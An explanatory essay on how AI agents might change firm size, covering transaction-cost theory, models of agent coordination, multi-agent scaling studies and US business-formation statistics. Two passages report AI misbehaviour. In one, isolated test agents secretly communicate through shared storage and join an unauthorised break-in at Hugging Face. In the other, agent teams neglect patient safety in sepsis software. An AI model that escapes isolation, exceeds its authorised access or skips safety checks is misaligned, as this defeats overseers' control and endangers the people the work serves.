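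Klein and Wieczorek describe a similar limit. In their account, the cost of an agent's work is the cost of computing plus the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it would do. Cheaper computing does not reduce the expected loss from errors. If one action in 1,000 goes wrong and the whole amount is lost, that loss is 20 cents on a $200 refund and $500 on a $500,000 contract.

Suppose the 30-task firm's $100 transaction cost consists of $50 for searching, bargaining and drafting, and $50 for checking the work and bearing the risk of mistakes. Agents cut the first part to $5 and leave the second unchanged, so t falls to $55. If they also halve c to $5, the firm does 11 tasks itself, one more than before, even though finding and hiring a supplier now costs a tenth as much.

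Hydari and Muzaffar chose their cases to illustrate their theory, not to test it. The theory is also about which tasks an organisation keeps rather than how many people it needs. A sole practitioner can take responsibility for a will just as a partner in a large law firm can, so the need for someone to answer for the work may keep it with a qualified person without keeping it in a large firm.

The range of work that can be handed over can also change. Robo-advisers, which manage savings by algorithm, operated under the existing rules for registered investment advisers, and in 2017 the staff of the US securities regulator explained what disclosure and oversight they expected. Insurance or certification could make it easier to hand over other kinds of work.

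### What computers did to firm size

Researchers had much the same argument about computers 40 years ago. In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986, with a fuller version in 1987), Malone, Yates and Benjamin predicted that information technology would shift business towards markets and away from decisions inside firms. They reasoned that an outside supplier can usually produce more cheaply because it serves many buyers, but dealing with it takes more information and more care. Computers make information easier to gather and process, which reduces the main disadvantage of buying from outside.

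Suppose a part costs $100 to make in-house and $90 from a supplier, while arranging the work costs $10 in-house and $30 with the supplier. Making the part costs $110 in total, and buying it costs $120. If computers cut both arranging costs by four-fifths, making it costs $102 and buying it costs $96. In the 30-task example, equal percentage cuts changed nothing because the work itself cost the same either way. Such cuts favour buying when outside suppliers can do the work for less.

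Malone and colleagues drew their evidence from airlines, where travel agents' share of bookings had risen from 35% to 70% once computer reservation systems let them compare flights. They foresaw "automated buyers' agents" that would choose a flight according to a traveller's preferences on price, departure time and window seats. They made an exception for complicated products designed for one customer, where they expected firms and their suppliers to draw closer together.

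Malone later made bolder forecasts. In 1998 he and Robert Laubacher wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* about an economy of "e-lancers", freelancers who find work and collaborate over computer networks. In *Rebirth of the guild* (2000), they expected many more people to move from job to job in this way, and proposed new guilds to provide the health insurance and pensions that had come from employers. In *The Future of Work* (2004), Malone wrote that webs of freelancers could sometimes do what big companies used to do, and do it better. He still expected more centralisation where economies of scale were overwhelming, as in some semiconductor manufacturing.

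The first data supported the prediction. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), by Malone, Erik Brynjolfsson, Vijay Gurbaxani and Ajit Kambil, tested it on US industries from 1976 to 1989, using four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Industries that invested more in computers later had smaller firms on average, and the drop was largest two to three years after the investment. Lorin Hitt's 1999 study of 549 large public companies linked heavier use of IT to less vertical integration, meaning that those companies did fewer stages of production themselves. Neither result proves that computers were the cause. Many big manufacturers were also cutting jobs in those years because of foreign competition, and it is hard to separate the two effects using industry averages.

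In trucking, the same device affected both sides of Coase's comparison. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard studied the computers that American truck operators began installing in their trucks in the late 1980s. The simpler ones recorded how a truck was driven, so a manager could see afterwards who had been speeding. More advanced ones also showed a dispatcher where the truck was, which made it easier to find a load for the return journey.

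In a 2003 paper, Baker and Hubbard compared manufacturers and retailers that used their own trucks with those that hired a trucking company. On-board computers that improved monitoring made employed drivers easier to manage, so companies moved more freight in their own trucks. Better matching of trucks with loads shifted freight to trucking companies, which have many customers and so a better chance of filling an empty truck on the way home. In a 2004 paper, they found that drivers were less likely to own their trucks after the computers arrived. Owning the truck had given drivers a reason to treat it well, and the computers gave them another by recording how they drove.

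Truck operators chose whether to install the computers, so the comparison is not a perfect experiment. It is still more informative about the mechanism than an industry average because it links particular features of the technology to particular changes in ownership. An AI agent that reviews every employee's work resembles the recorder, one that finds customers for idle equipment resembles the dispatcher's system, and many agents will do both.

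From the 1990s, US firms instead grew larger on average. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports significant growth in average firm size, especially in finance, wholesale, retail and services. In retail, the average market share of an industry's four largest firms rose from 30% in the 1990s to above 40% in the 2010s, according to ProMarket, an online publication about competition. Walmart, which used computers to run its supply chain and repeat the same methods across its stores, grew from 9% of its market in 1987 to about 30% around 2000.

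Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the link between IT and firm size with census records on about 5,000 US firms. A 1% rise in IT intensity, roughly how much IT a firm uses for its size, was associated with more than $1 million in extra sales. Employment grew less, and in the stricter tests the effect on employment disappeared. They call this pattern "scale without mass". Larger firms gained more than smaller ones, partly because IT helped them run more sites and enter more local markets.

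The study's statistical results suggest that IT caused at least some of the growth in sales. But the effect on whole industries was small. A 1% rise in IT intensity went with a 0.01% rise in the sales share of an industry's four largest firms, so even doubling IT intensity would raise that share by only about 1%. IT use has much more than doubled since the 1990s, but other causes, such as mergers, could also have contributed to the rise in concentration.

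Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain the reversal with Coase's ratio. Early computers mostly lowered the cost of dealing with other firms. Later software put a whole company's orders, accounts and staff records in one system, so headquarters could see what a distant branch was doing and send it instructions. The cost of organising work inside the firm then fell faster than the cost of buying it outside. Much of the software's cost is also fixed, so a chain with 1,000 shops pays far less per shop than one with three.

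Other research on leading firms fits this account. David Autor and colleagues showed in 2020 that sales in many US industries had shifted towards "superstar" firms, which pay out a smaller share of their revenue in wages. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg found that leading firms in services, retail and wholesale grew between 1977 and 2013 by opening in more towns rather than by getting bigger in each one. They attributed this to technologies that cost a lot to adopt but then lower costs everywhere. A small-town café may therefore have to compete with a national chain for the first time, even though the chain's local branch is no larger than the café.

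The forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s were partly right. A company can buy more from others instead of doing the work itself and still grow much larger in sales, as many leading firms seem to have done. Walmart, for example, makes very little of what it sells, and its computers helped it buy from thousands of suppliers. But the stronger forecast, that networks of freelancers would replace big companies across much of the economy, was wrong.

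### Where the comparison with AI breaks

Online marketplaces made it easy to find a freelance designer, but the client still had to explain the job, check the drafts and argue about the refund. Klein and Wieczorek suggest this is one reason such marketplaces did not dissolve firms. AI agents can do some of the explaining, checking and arguing, so they could lower parts of t that the internet barely reduced. The accountability problem suggests they will lower t less for audits than for logo design.

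Many economists also expected online shopping, by making prices easier to compare, to lead sellers to charge nearly the same price for the same thing, but this largely didn't happen. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that human attention may be part of the reason, because as people became more productive, they gave up more by spending an hour comparing prices. An agent's time does not become scarce in that way. But sellers can respond by making their prices harder to compare, or by tailoring products so closely to each buyer that no exact comparison exists, and agents could help them do both.

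In the 1990s, a chain like Walmart spent heavily on its own software and spread the cost over its shops. A solo founder today can rent the same AI model as a large company and pay according to use, which removes one advantage of size. But large firms still have more data, well-tested procedures to copy from one branch to the next and staff who know where things go wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that earlier computers raised productivity only after companies had spent years building up such assets. If AI agents make it easier to copy a good procedure across 1,000 branches, they could favour very large firms, as some economic models of AI predict.

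The history of computers is also a reason to distrust early results. Data up to 1989 linked computers to smaller firms, but the relationship with sales reversed after companies spent another decade installing firm-wide systems. AI agents that can run a shop's accounts or rewrite a large program are much newer than office computers were in 1989. The first companies to use them may be small because small companies can change quickly, so their size would not show how large companies using agents will be once big firms have reorganised around them too.

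## Could AI produce a few giant firms instead?

Coordination costs eventually stop a company from growing, but many of these costs come from human habits, such as misreading instructions or protecting one's own department, that AI agents might avoid. If ten thousand agents could work together as smoothly as six people in one room, the limit on firm size that Coase described would rise substantially or disappear.

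Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model this possibility mathematically in *Organizing Intelligence*. All three work at Google DeepMind, though the paper does not represent the company's views. In their model, firms become larger when agents get better at working together, but not when agents only get better at their individual tasks.

### Competence and coordination

The model gives every worker, human or AI, two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as writing code. Coordination is the ability to work with others, which includes understanding instructions, passing work on without losing details and pursuing the same goal. In a firm of m workers, output per worker is

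competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y ÷ (1 + m)

where y is the workers' average coordination ability. The term with e is the gain from dividing up the work, which grows quickly in a small firm and never exceeds 5.75. Workers also build on what their colleagues have done, which is the term (1 + m)^y, but they have to spread their attention over more colleagues, which is why the formula divides by 1 + m. If y is below 1, the lost attention eventually outweighs the gains.

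Near any given size, one more worker adds a proportion of about 1.75/(1 + m)² through the division of work and costs about (1 − y)/(1 + m) in lost attention. The firm is at its best size when the two are equal, which gives

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

Competence has dropped out, because it multiplies output by the same amount at every size.

| Average coordination (y) | Best size (m*) | Output per worker if competence is 1 |
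|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 workers | 2.76 |
| 0.95 | 34 workers | 4.58 |
| 0.99 | 174 workers | 5.41 |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 5.75 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Keeps growing |

The sizes are not realistic, since the model gives most of its people a coordination score of 0.75, and plenty of human companies have far more than six employees. The important result is how fast the best size rises as y approaches 1. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the best firm five times as large but raises output per worker by only 18%. A firm of 34 could offset that disadvantage if, for example, it knew its customers better. When y is above 1, the larger firm's advantage has no limit.

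### Why human teams can beat a better AI

Imas and colleagues illustrate the model with 14 people, including six coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing and six writers who score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores. They use this kind of average, which the lower score pulls down, because good software with unreadable instructions is still a poor product. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5.

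The last two people are coordinators, who score 1 on both tasks and 0.97 on coordination, where everyone else scores 0.75. Adding one coordinator to six specialists raises the team's average enough to make seven the best size. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone but earns 2.41 in a team, in units where running one copy of an AI costs 1.

The 14 people, each tested alone, have an average competence of 1.69. An AI that matched this average would still be far behind a mixed team, and adding more copies would not help, because every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses. Tests that score one AI against one person can therefore overstate how soon companies of AI agents will outcompete companies of people.

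### Four kinds of AI

The paper then adds AI to this economy, with two markets. In the large market, buyers will take any amount a firm could make, while the small market has a limited number of customers. The AI comes in four versions. "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is at least as good as the average person tested alone, in both competence and coordination. Supercompetent AI beats every person at every task but coordinates no better than the threshold of 1. Supercooperative AI passes the threshold but doesn't beat the best people at their tasks. Superintelligent AI beats every person at every task and passes the threshold.

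| Kind of AI | Task skill | Coordination | Large market | Small market | People with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | Many small firms, human and AI | AI firms of about 7 copies | All 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | Many small AI firms, with the two coordinators | Mostly teams of human specialists | All 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant AI firm | Human teams and a mixed firm | 12 specialists, about one coordinator |
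| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | One giant AI firm | Human teams and some AI | 12 specialists |

Supercompetent AI is about seven times as skilled as minimal AGI, yet the best AI firm still has about seven copies. Supercooperative AI is only as skilled as minimal AGI, but it takes over the large market. The small market stays mixed because it has too few customers for a giant firm to use its advantage.

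The coordinators' jobs also depend on which of the agents' abilities improves. When agents are skilled but bad at working together, the coordinators do relatively well and earn more than the specialists. Once agents coordinate better than these workers, firms need fewer human coordinators. About one of the two still has a job with supercooperative AI, and neither does with superintelligent AI. The specialists keep their jobs in all four cases, but their pay falls from 4.15 before AI to 0.27 with superintelligent AI, where not working is worth 0.25. Imas and colleagues say these results describe AI just past the threshold, and they do not model jobs if AI improves further.

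### Shrinking, jumping and shrinking again

Firm size need not move in only one direction between these cases. For example, a design agency whose staff have a coordination ability of 0.85 has a best size of about 11. If it replaces half its staff with AI agents that are skilled and cheap but coordinate at only 0.65, average coordination ability falls to 0.75 and the best size falls to six, with three people and three agents. The firm shrinks because the agents coordinate poorly, even though their skill makes them worth hiring.

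Later versions of the agents coordinate at 0.95, better than the staff. If the agency is then three-quarters AI, its average is 0.925 and its best size is 22. Imas and colleagues show that growth can then lead to more growth. Good coordination is worth more in a larger firm, so the firm uses a larger share of agents, which raises its average and lets it grow again. When AI agents coordinate worse than people, changes in the mix of people and agents can limit growth instead.

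The jump comes when the agents' coordination passes 1. A firm of AI agents might then process every insurance claim in a country with 10,000 agents. If better coordination doubles each agent's output and lower prices bring in a fifth more claims, the firm needs only 6,000 agents. Its workforce shrinks by 40%, but it keeps the whole market. Size in this model means the number of people and agents, so a solo founder with six agents counts as a firm of seven, and a company with no employees can be a giant.

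Jobs can also disappear gradually or all at once. In one example, the agents' coordination stays at 0.96 while their skill improves, and a mixed firm gradually cuts its specialists from about 4.6 to none. In another, skill stays fixed while coordination rises, and all 12 specialists keep working until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human teams, and all 12 jobs disappear at once because the human firms close instead of shrinking. An improvement in coordination too small to show up in an AI test could therefore affect jobs more than a large improvement in skill.

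### What the general result requires

The result about giant firms does not depend on the example's numbers. Suppose a large AI-only firm with a workforce of m produces output roughly proportional to m^γ. In the example, γ (gamma) equals the agents' coordination ability. Imas and colleagues prove that if γ is below 1, every firm's share of the market shrinks towards zero as the market grows, because the industry expands by adding more firms of similar size. If γ is above 1, almost all output comes from firms as large as the market.

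When γ is 1.25, producing 32 times the output costs about 16 times as much. Two equal firms splitting the market would together spend about 15% more than one firm serving all of it, so the single firm would outcompete them.

This proof covers markets that grow without limit, so it does not show that a real, limited market would change suddenly. It assumes that firms can rent any number of copies of an AI at a constant price, that they break even, and that an outsider can replace the whole industry with a new one if no worker or customer would be worse off. Under these assumptions a giant wins only by being cheapest, so the model leaves out the legal barriers, loyal customers and long contracts that protect less efficient firms. Imas and colleagues think that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking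 over, and they call their results scenarios, not forecasts.

The model also leaves out half of Coase's comparison, the cost of buying from other firms. Each firm in it makes everything with its own workers and cannot buy a service from another firm. Agents good enough to coordinate with thousands of colleagues might also deal well with another company's agents, which would make buying cheaper too. Copies of an agent inside one firm would still have some advantage, since they can share all their working files, while companies keep secrets from one another. But without the cost of buying, the model cannot show how much a firm would do itself.

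### Firms that spread across industries

A giant firm in the model dominates one market, but Hadfield and Koh also discuss firms that spread into many. They argue that the obstacles to growth seem to come from people rather than from companies as such. People communicate slowly and most would rather work less, while developers could in principle design agents not to shirk.

Hadfield and Koh suggest that data could favor large companies within a single market. An agent that handles insurance claims produces records of what went wrong, which the company can use to train the agent. Human managers also learn from experience, but a company has to teach each new manager separately, whereas it can give an improved agent to every branch at once. A company with more customers collects more records, improves faster and may attract still more customers. Hadfield and Koh do not measure how strong this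 effect is.

The argument about scope begins with the cost of keeping very different skills in one company. A maker of accounting software that wanted to run hotels would need people who understood laundry, breakfast and late arrivals, and managers who could judge their work. Agents might make this easier by applying what they learn in one field to another and by reducing the cost of managing unrelated activities.

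Hadfield and Koh cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their skills or split to divide them. As the cost of holding varied skills falls and different markets come to need similar skills, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries. Hadfield and Koh note that these firms would not necessarily have the power to raise prices, and that agents might also speed up research and create new industries. Koh helped write both this model and *Organizing Intelligence*, so their predictions are not fully independent.

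### Why other models keep firms small

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) builds on Garicano's help-desk model, in which workers pass the problems they can't solve to an expert, and does not predict giant firms. Its firms have at most two layers, the workers and one expert. If workers can solve a share z of problems and each request for help takes a fraction h of the expert's time, the expert can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers. With h at one half, an expert can support about 3.5 AI workers that solve 42.5% of problems, or about 13 that solve 85%.

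Better AI enlarges a human expert's team, but the expert's time still limits the team's size. The two-layer rule prevents the firm from adding managers above the expert. Firms have no fixed costs to spread over more sales, and all of them can rent the same AI. Under these assumptions, a giant firm would have no advantage over many small ones.

In their model, AI changes who does which job. Autonomous AI that knows about as much as ordinary workers takes over routine work, and some of those workers become experts. Autonomous AI that knows as much as the experts pushes some of them back into routine work, while the remaining experts supervise larger teams. This more knowledgeable AI also advises the least knowledgeable people.

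The answer is different if technology or the law limits AI to giving advice. One human expert then cannot direct a team of AI workers, an arrangement close to an agent-run company with a solo founder, because the AI cannot produce anything itself. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI, but the least knowledgeable people earn more.

Ide and Talamàs assume that an AI agent that cannot solve a problem fails or asks for help. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent may give a wrong answer that looks right, so someone has to check. In its model, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises as AI improves. At first AI may replace junior staff without much reducing the need for experts, and it saves a lot of the experts' time only later. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh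 and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) finds that AI flattens a hierarchy only if the firm can remove a layer of managers without raising its costs.

| Model | What limits a firm | What AI changes | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imas and colleagues | Losses from working together | Copies may coordinate better than people | One giant in a very large market, once coordination passes 1 |
| Chen, Elliott and Koh | The cost of keeping varied skills | Lowers it, and makes skills more transferable | A few firms across many industries |
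| Ide and Talamàs | An expert's time | Adds cheap workers or advisers | No giants, but larger teams for some experts |
| Xu and colleagues | An expert's time, including checking | Does work but makes hidden mistakes | Smaller teams per expert, then larger ones |

The main disagreement is about whether humans remain a bottleneck. If a person has to check or decide something for every hundred jobs, a company's output cannot grow much faster than the number of people available to do this. That limit disappears if agents can check one another reliably, and the models that produce giant firms become more relevant.

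### Copying the best workers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a bolder case in an essay, *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), written with help from the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines companies whose workers and managers are all AI systems able to do almost anything a person can. Google could run a million copies of its best engineer, or copy a whole team that works well together and give it a thousand projects. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, read every piece of code and answer every customer.

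The essay also imagines AI copies merging what they learn by passing it back to a central AI, which would send improved copies out again. In Williamson's model of hierarchy, losing 10% of control at each of four levels left 10,000 workers producing what 6,561 would with no loss of control. If copies of one mind lost only 1% at each level, the figure would be about 9,600. Human companies also struggle to reproduce themselves because a successful factory's habits exist in its people, while an AI company could copy the habits along with the workers.

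Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and did not think one firm would inevitably take over the economy. A company's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and market profits and losses correct them. A company that had absorbed its customers and competitors would lose much of that correction.

Local knowledge is a more immediate difficulty. A copy of the world's best hotel manager would not know that the lift in one building sticks in wet weather, or that half the town's visitors come for a particular festival, unless the hotel's staff noticed and told it. Merging spreads only what some copy has already learned. Andon Labs' café agent ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove, though any barista could have told it there wasn't one. Copies can also spread a bad decision to a thousand hotels in one morning. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies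 of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes, so the mistakes don't average out as those of a thousand different managers might.

Limited demand would stop many firms from growing long before coordination problems did. In one example from Imas and colleagues, an AI-only firm at its best size of about 43 copies would make 610 units in a market that buys 153. Demand would also limit a firm in the hypothetical town with 1,200 bookkeeping clients. A giant firm could still serve many towns, as retail chains do, but only if clients in each one accepted a distant supplier.

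The essay also assumes that copies would have no private interests. People engage in office politics partly because they want promotions, but agents can come to pursue something other than the company's goal without wanting a career. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers cannot be sure what a trained agent is trying to achieve. Imas and colleagues recount that in security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They posted 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would score them. About 700 joined an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had given them that goal.

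Rivals could also rent the same AI workers. Ide and Talamàs cite a survey of about 100 Fortune 500 companies in which 94% used existing AI models and 6% built their own. If every firm can hire the same brilliant engineer, none gains an advantage from it. Patel expects the advantage to shift to data and intellectual property. General Motors could hire engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would not have Tesla's self-driving software or the millions of hours of driving data behind it.

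Giant firms could still emerge if every firm had access to the same models. In *Organizing Intelligence*, every firm can rent the same AI, but one firm takes the large market when agents coordinate well enough, because a larger team of identical agents produces more per agent. Equal access would make it easier to challenge a giant that raised its prices, but the challenger would also have to be very large.

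### How well agents work together now

Early evidence puts agents well below the threshold of 1. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord (2026) that γ lies between 0.48 and 0.68, which means that doubling the number of agents raises output by about 39% to 60%. With those values, the formula for the best team size gives roughly two to four agents. This estimate ignores the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using a team. A company might pay for ten agents to do in a day what one would do in a week.

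Other results point the same way but come from older systems. A 2025 paper by Cemri and colleagues found that teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the system, often because agents misunderstood one another, lost information or checked work badly. Those failure rates alone don't show how a single agent would have done, but Kim and colleagues made that comparison in December 2025. They found that extra agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the last, and that agents working without coordination amplified errors up to 17.2 times.

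Teams of more recent models still show diminishing returns to size. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents as a group, Anthropic tested teams of one to 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, and scores kept rising with team size but by less and less. In the paper's own tests, code output grew more slowly than the team, while messages grew faster. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that extra agents at first made each agent more efficient, before coordination overhead outweighed the gain.

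The cost of running a team of AI agents can rise faster than its results improve. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as teams grew, while the amount of text the models processed rose with the square of the number of agents. At that rate, a team of 20 costs four times as much to run as a team of ten. In the logic and algebra tests, accuracy for one older model, Llama 3.1 70B, fell by 27% when the team grew from one agent to eight.

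Part of the problem is that copies of a model give similar answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 freely available models in teams of up to 30 agents. On questions with one right answer, the chance that at least one agent found it rose by 5 to 20 percentage points as the team grew. But majority voting captured almost none of this gain because most agents kept choosing the model's usual answer. Letting agents revise their answers after seeing others' helped a lot, and seeing one other agent's answer helped almost as much as seeing 29. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), by the same researchers, proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team add independent evidence.

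Better methods might change this. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents working on the same long task wrote short notes that the others could search. Sharing notes improved both the individual agents' work and the team's result.

Some work also divides easily. OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents at once in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. *Avalon-M1* recounts that human researchers chose which version of the problem each group would attack, moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups. Nobody tried the same problem with a single agent. OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom Imas and colleagues cite, attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and says that agents trained together easily end up working separately.

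A team can also neglect a problem that each member would have dealt with if working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. Those goals conflict, because even treating 27 of the 28 test patients with sepsis and none of the other 72 would cost about $1,445 a patient.

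A single agent tended to favour catching cases, while a team of one project manager and eight coders, all copies of the same model, leaned much further towards saving money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A team's behaviour on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

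Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI read the agents' transcripts to find the cause. Coders in a team were less likely to run the finished software on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it would miss sick patients. Those who did notice were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat it as someone else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one of the five models.

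Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work. The study covered only Claude models. Because the two goals conflict, a team that missed more patients also spent less, so the study measured which goal a team neglected rather than the overall quality of its work.

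The remedy resembles the monitor in Alchian and Demsetz's theory, but the monitor is another agent, so the extra layer uses computing time instead of requiring a salary. However, a company with thousands of agents would need many such leads, and other agents to settle disputes between them. If the leads are all copies of the same model, they may also share blind spots, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI boss did.

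## Are more companies being started, and by whom?

Americans filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026 (Nordqvist, *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*, 2026). A business application is a request for an employer tax number and the earliest official sign that someone may be starting a company. That was 6.0% fewer applications than the 534,947 filed in September (Census Bureau, *Business Formation Statistics*, 2026). It was still about 72% above the 2018–2019 monthly average of 292,344 (Duprey, *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, 2026).

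The Census Bureau projects that between 5% and 6% of these applicants in each month will have employees within four quarters (29,022 of the September applicants and 27,867 of the October ones). AI agents that let people start companies without staff would produce this pattern, but so would several other things, and the boom in applications began before ChatGPT existed.

### What an application counts

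Any business that pays wages must by law have an employer tax number, but a freelancer can work without one. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), the economist Steven Davis explained that solo owners tend to apply when they want business insurance, credit in the company's name or a limited liability company. The count of applications therefore misses some people who work for themselves and includes others who apply but never sell anything. Someone who sets up three companies counts three times.

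The Census Bureau tracks when each month's business applicants first owe payroll tax, but its records take years to show this. In *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026), the actual results for the four quarters after application end with people who applied in December 2022, one month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. All later figures are projections from a statistical model. If agents now let founders manage without a first employee, a model fitted to earlier founders will overstate hiring, and nobody will know by how much until the payroll records are available.

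| Month in 2026 | Applications | Applicants who gave a date for first wages | Projected to have employees within four quarters | Projected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 496,443 | 38,235 | 28,994 | 5.8% |
| June | 531,423 | 35,695 | 29,741 | 5.6% |
| October | 501,609 | 34,131 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

Some founders take longer to hire, but the Census Bureau still expects fewer than 8% of the June applicants (41,042) to have employees within eight quarters.

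Finder, a comparison website, reports that since 2005 an average of 10.2% of US business applications have been projected to lead to new employers. At that rate, the 292,344 applications in an average month of 2018 and 2019 would have led to about 29,800 new employers, slightly more than the number projected for October 2026. The comparison is rough because the share varied from year to year, but it suggests that the US now gets about 200,000 more applications a month and hardly any more new employers.

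The Census Bureau also publishes a narrower series of "high-propensity" applications, the ones most likely to lead to a payroll. An application qualifies if it comes from a corporation, if the applicant plans to hire or gives a date for first wages, or if the business is in an industry where new firms often hire, such as restaurants. These criteria are crude enough to include a plumber who intends to work alone, because of the trade, and a solo founder who incorporates to attract investors.

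In January 2026, the Census Bureau removed applications connected with internet sales from its high-propensity and corporate series, after reviewing which characteristics go with later hiring (*Business Formation Statistics, February 2026*, 2026). It recalculated both series from the beginning, so comparisons within the current data are sound. But anyone who compares a high-propensity figure from a 2025 article with a current one may mistake the new definition for a fall in hiring plans. The change does not affect the total number of applications.

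### Growth in the sectors that use AI most

*AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, compares business applications across sectors to look for the effect of AI. Palagashvili, a labour economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, subtracted high-propensity applications from the total to leave those without signs of hiring. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, these rose 26.8% in four sectors where AI use is high (professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance) and fell 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade, where AI use is low.

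Over the same two years, likely-employer applications in the four AI-exposed sectors fell 6.4%, so all the growth there came from people who showed no sign of planning to hire. In the Hoover Institution interview, Palagashvili said the two groups of sectors had moved roughly in parallel from 2015, even during the pandemic boom, and diverged mostly in the second half of 2024.

A household survey shows a similar pattern. In the ten occupations most exposed to AI, the number of self-employed people without employees was 20% higher in 2025 than in 2022 and 2023. In the ten least exposed occupations, which include roofers and dining room attendants, that number hardly changed. Among management analysts, most of whom do consulting, the share who were self-employed without employees rose from 5.6% to 7.0% by early 2026, while total employment kept growing.

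Palagashvili gives the explanation that Coase's theory suggests. A consultant once needed colleagues to research, edit, make slides and schedule meetings, but AI now does enough of this work for the consultant to leave the firm. In the terms of the bookkeeping example, the minimum efficient scale has fallen. But she says her results are descriptive, not causal, and cannot rule out as causes other changes that affected particular sectors.

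The comparison group also calls for caution because it contains only two sectors, and either could have had a bad two years for reasons unrelated to AI. The construction applications in it come mostly from builders, because the Census Bureau's definition treats plumbers, electricians and other specialist trades as likely employers whatever their plans. The comparison therefore would not have shown a surge of solo electricians.

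*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) uses all 19 sectors, which avoids the problem of choosing two groups. Each sector's exposure score depends on its occupations and on how much AI's abilities overlap with the tasks in those occupations.

| Sector | Exposure score | Change in applications, October 2022 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | +6.7% |
| Professional services | 1.71 | +45.8% |
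| Information | 1.11 | +38.3% |
| Retail | −0.05 | +10.4% |
| Transport and warehousing | −0.95 | −10.3% |
| Construction | −1.10 | +7.1% |
| Hotels and restaurants | −1.12 | +14.3% |

On average, applications grew about 15 percentage points faster in a sector that scored one point higher. Finance is one obvious exception. It has the highest score, but its applications grew more slowly than those for restaurants, perhaps because an insurance broker needs a licence as well as software. When Gallacher split the economy into 83 narrower industries, the link was close to zero if every industry counted equally, and about 11 percentage points if larger industries counted for more.

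Gallacher's results also show why Palagashvili's 6.4% fall in the exposed sectors doesn't prove that AI keeps founders from hiring. Gallacher's estimates imply that likely-employer applications fell by about 13% in a sector with an exposure score of zero and by about 1% in a sector with a score of one. Applications with a planned date for first wages fell by about 28% and 17%, respectively. The periods differ, since Gallacher starts in October 2022 and Palagashvili in 2024, but founders who plan to hire seem to have become rarer in most of the economy, and the drop was smaller where AI is more useful.

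The studies differ on when the effect began. Gallacher finds a small rise in early 2023 that faded, then a second that began in May 2024 and kept growing until the data ended in March 2026. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, find an effect from the first quarter of 2023 that grew steadily. They measured exposure by the tasks people gave to Anthropic's Claude, and estimate that after ChatGPT's release, highly exposed industries had 20% more start-up formation than less exposed ones. Marchesi and Tang, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, also report a significant increase, using data that end in the third quarter of 2023.

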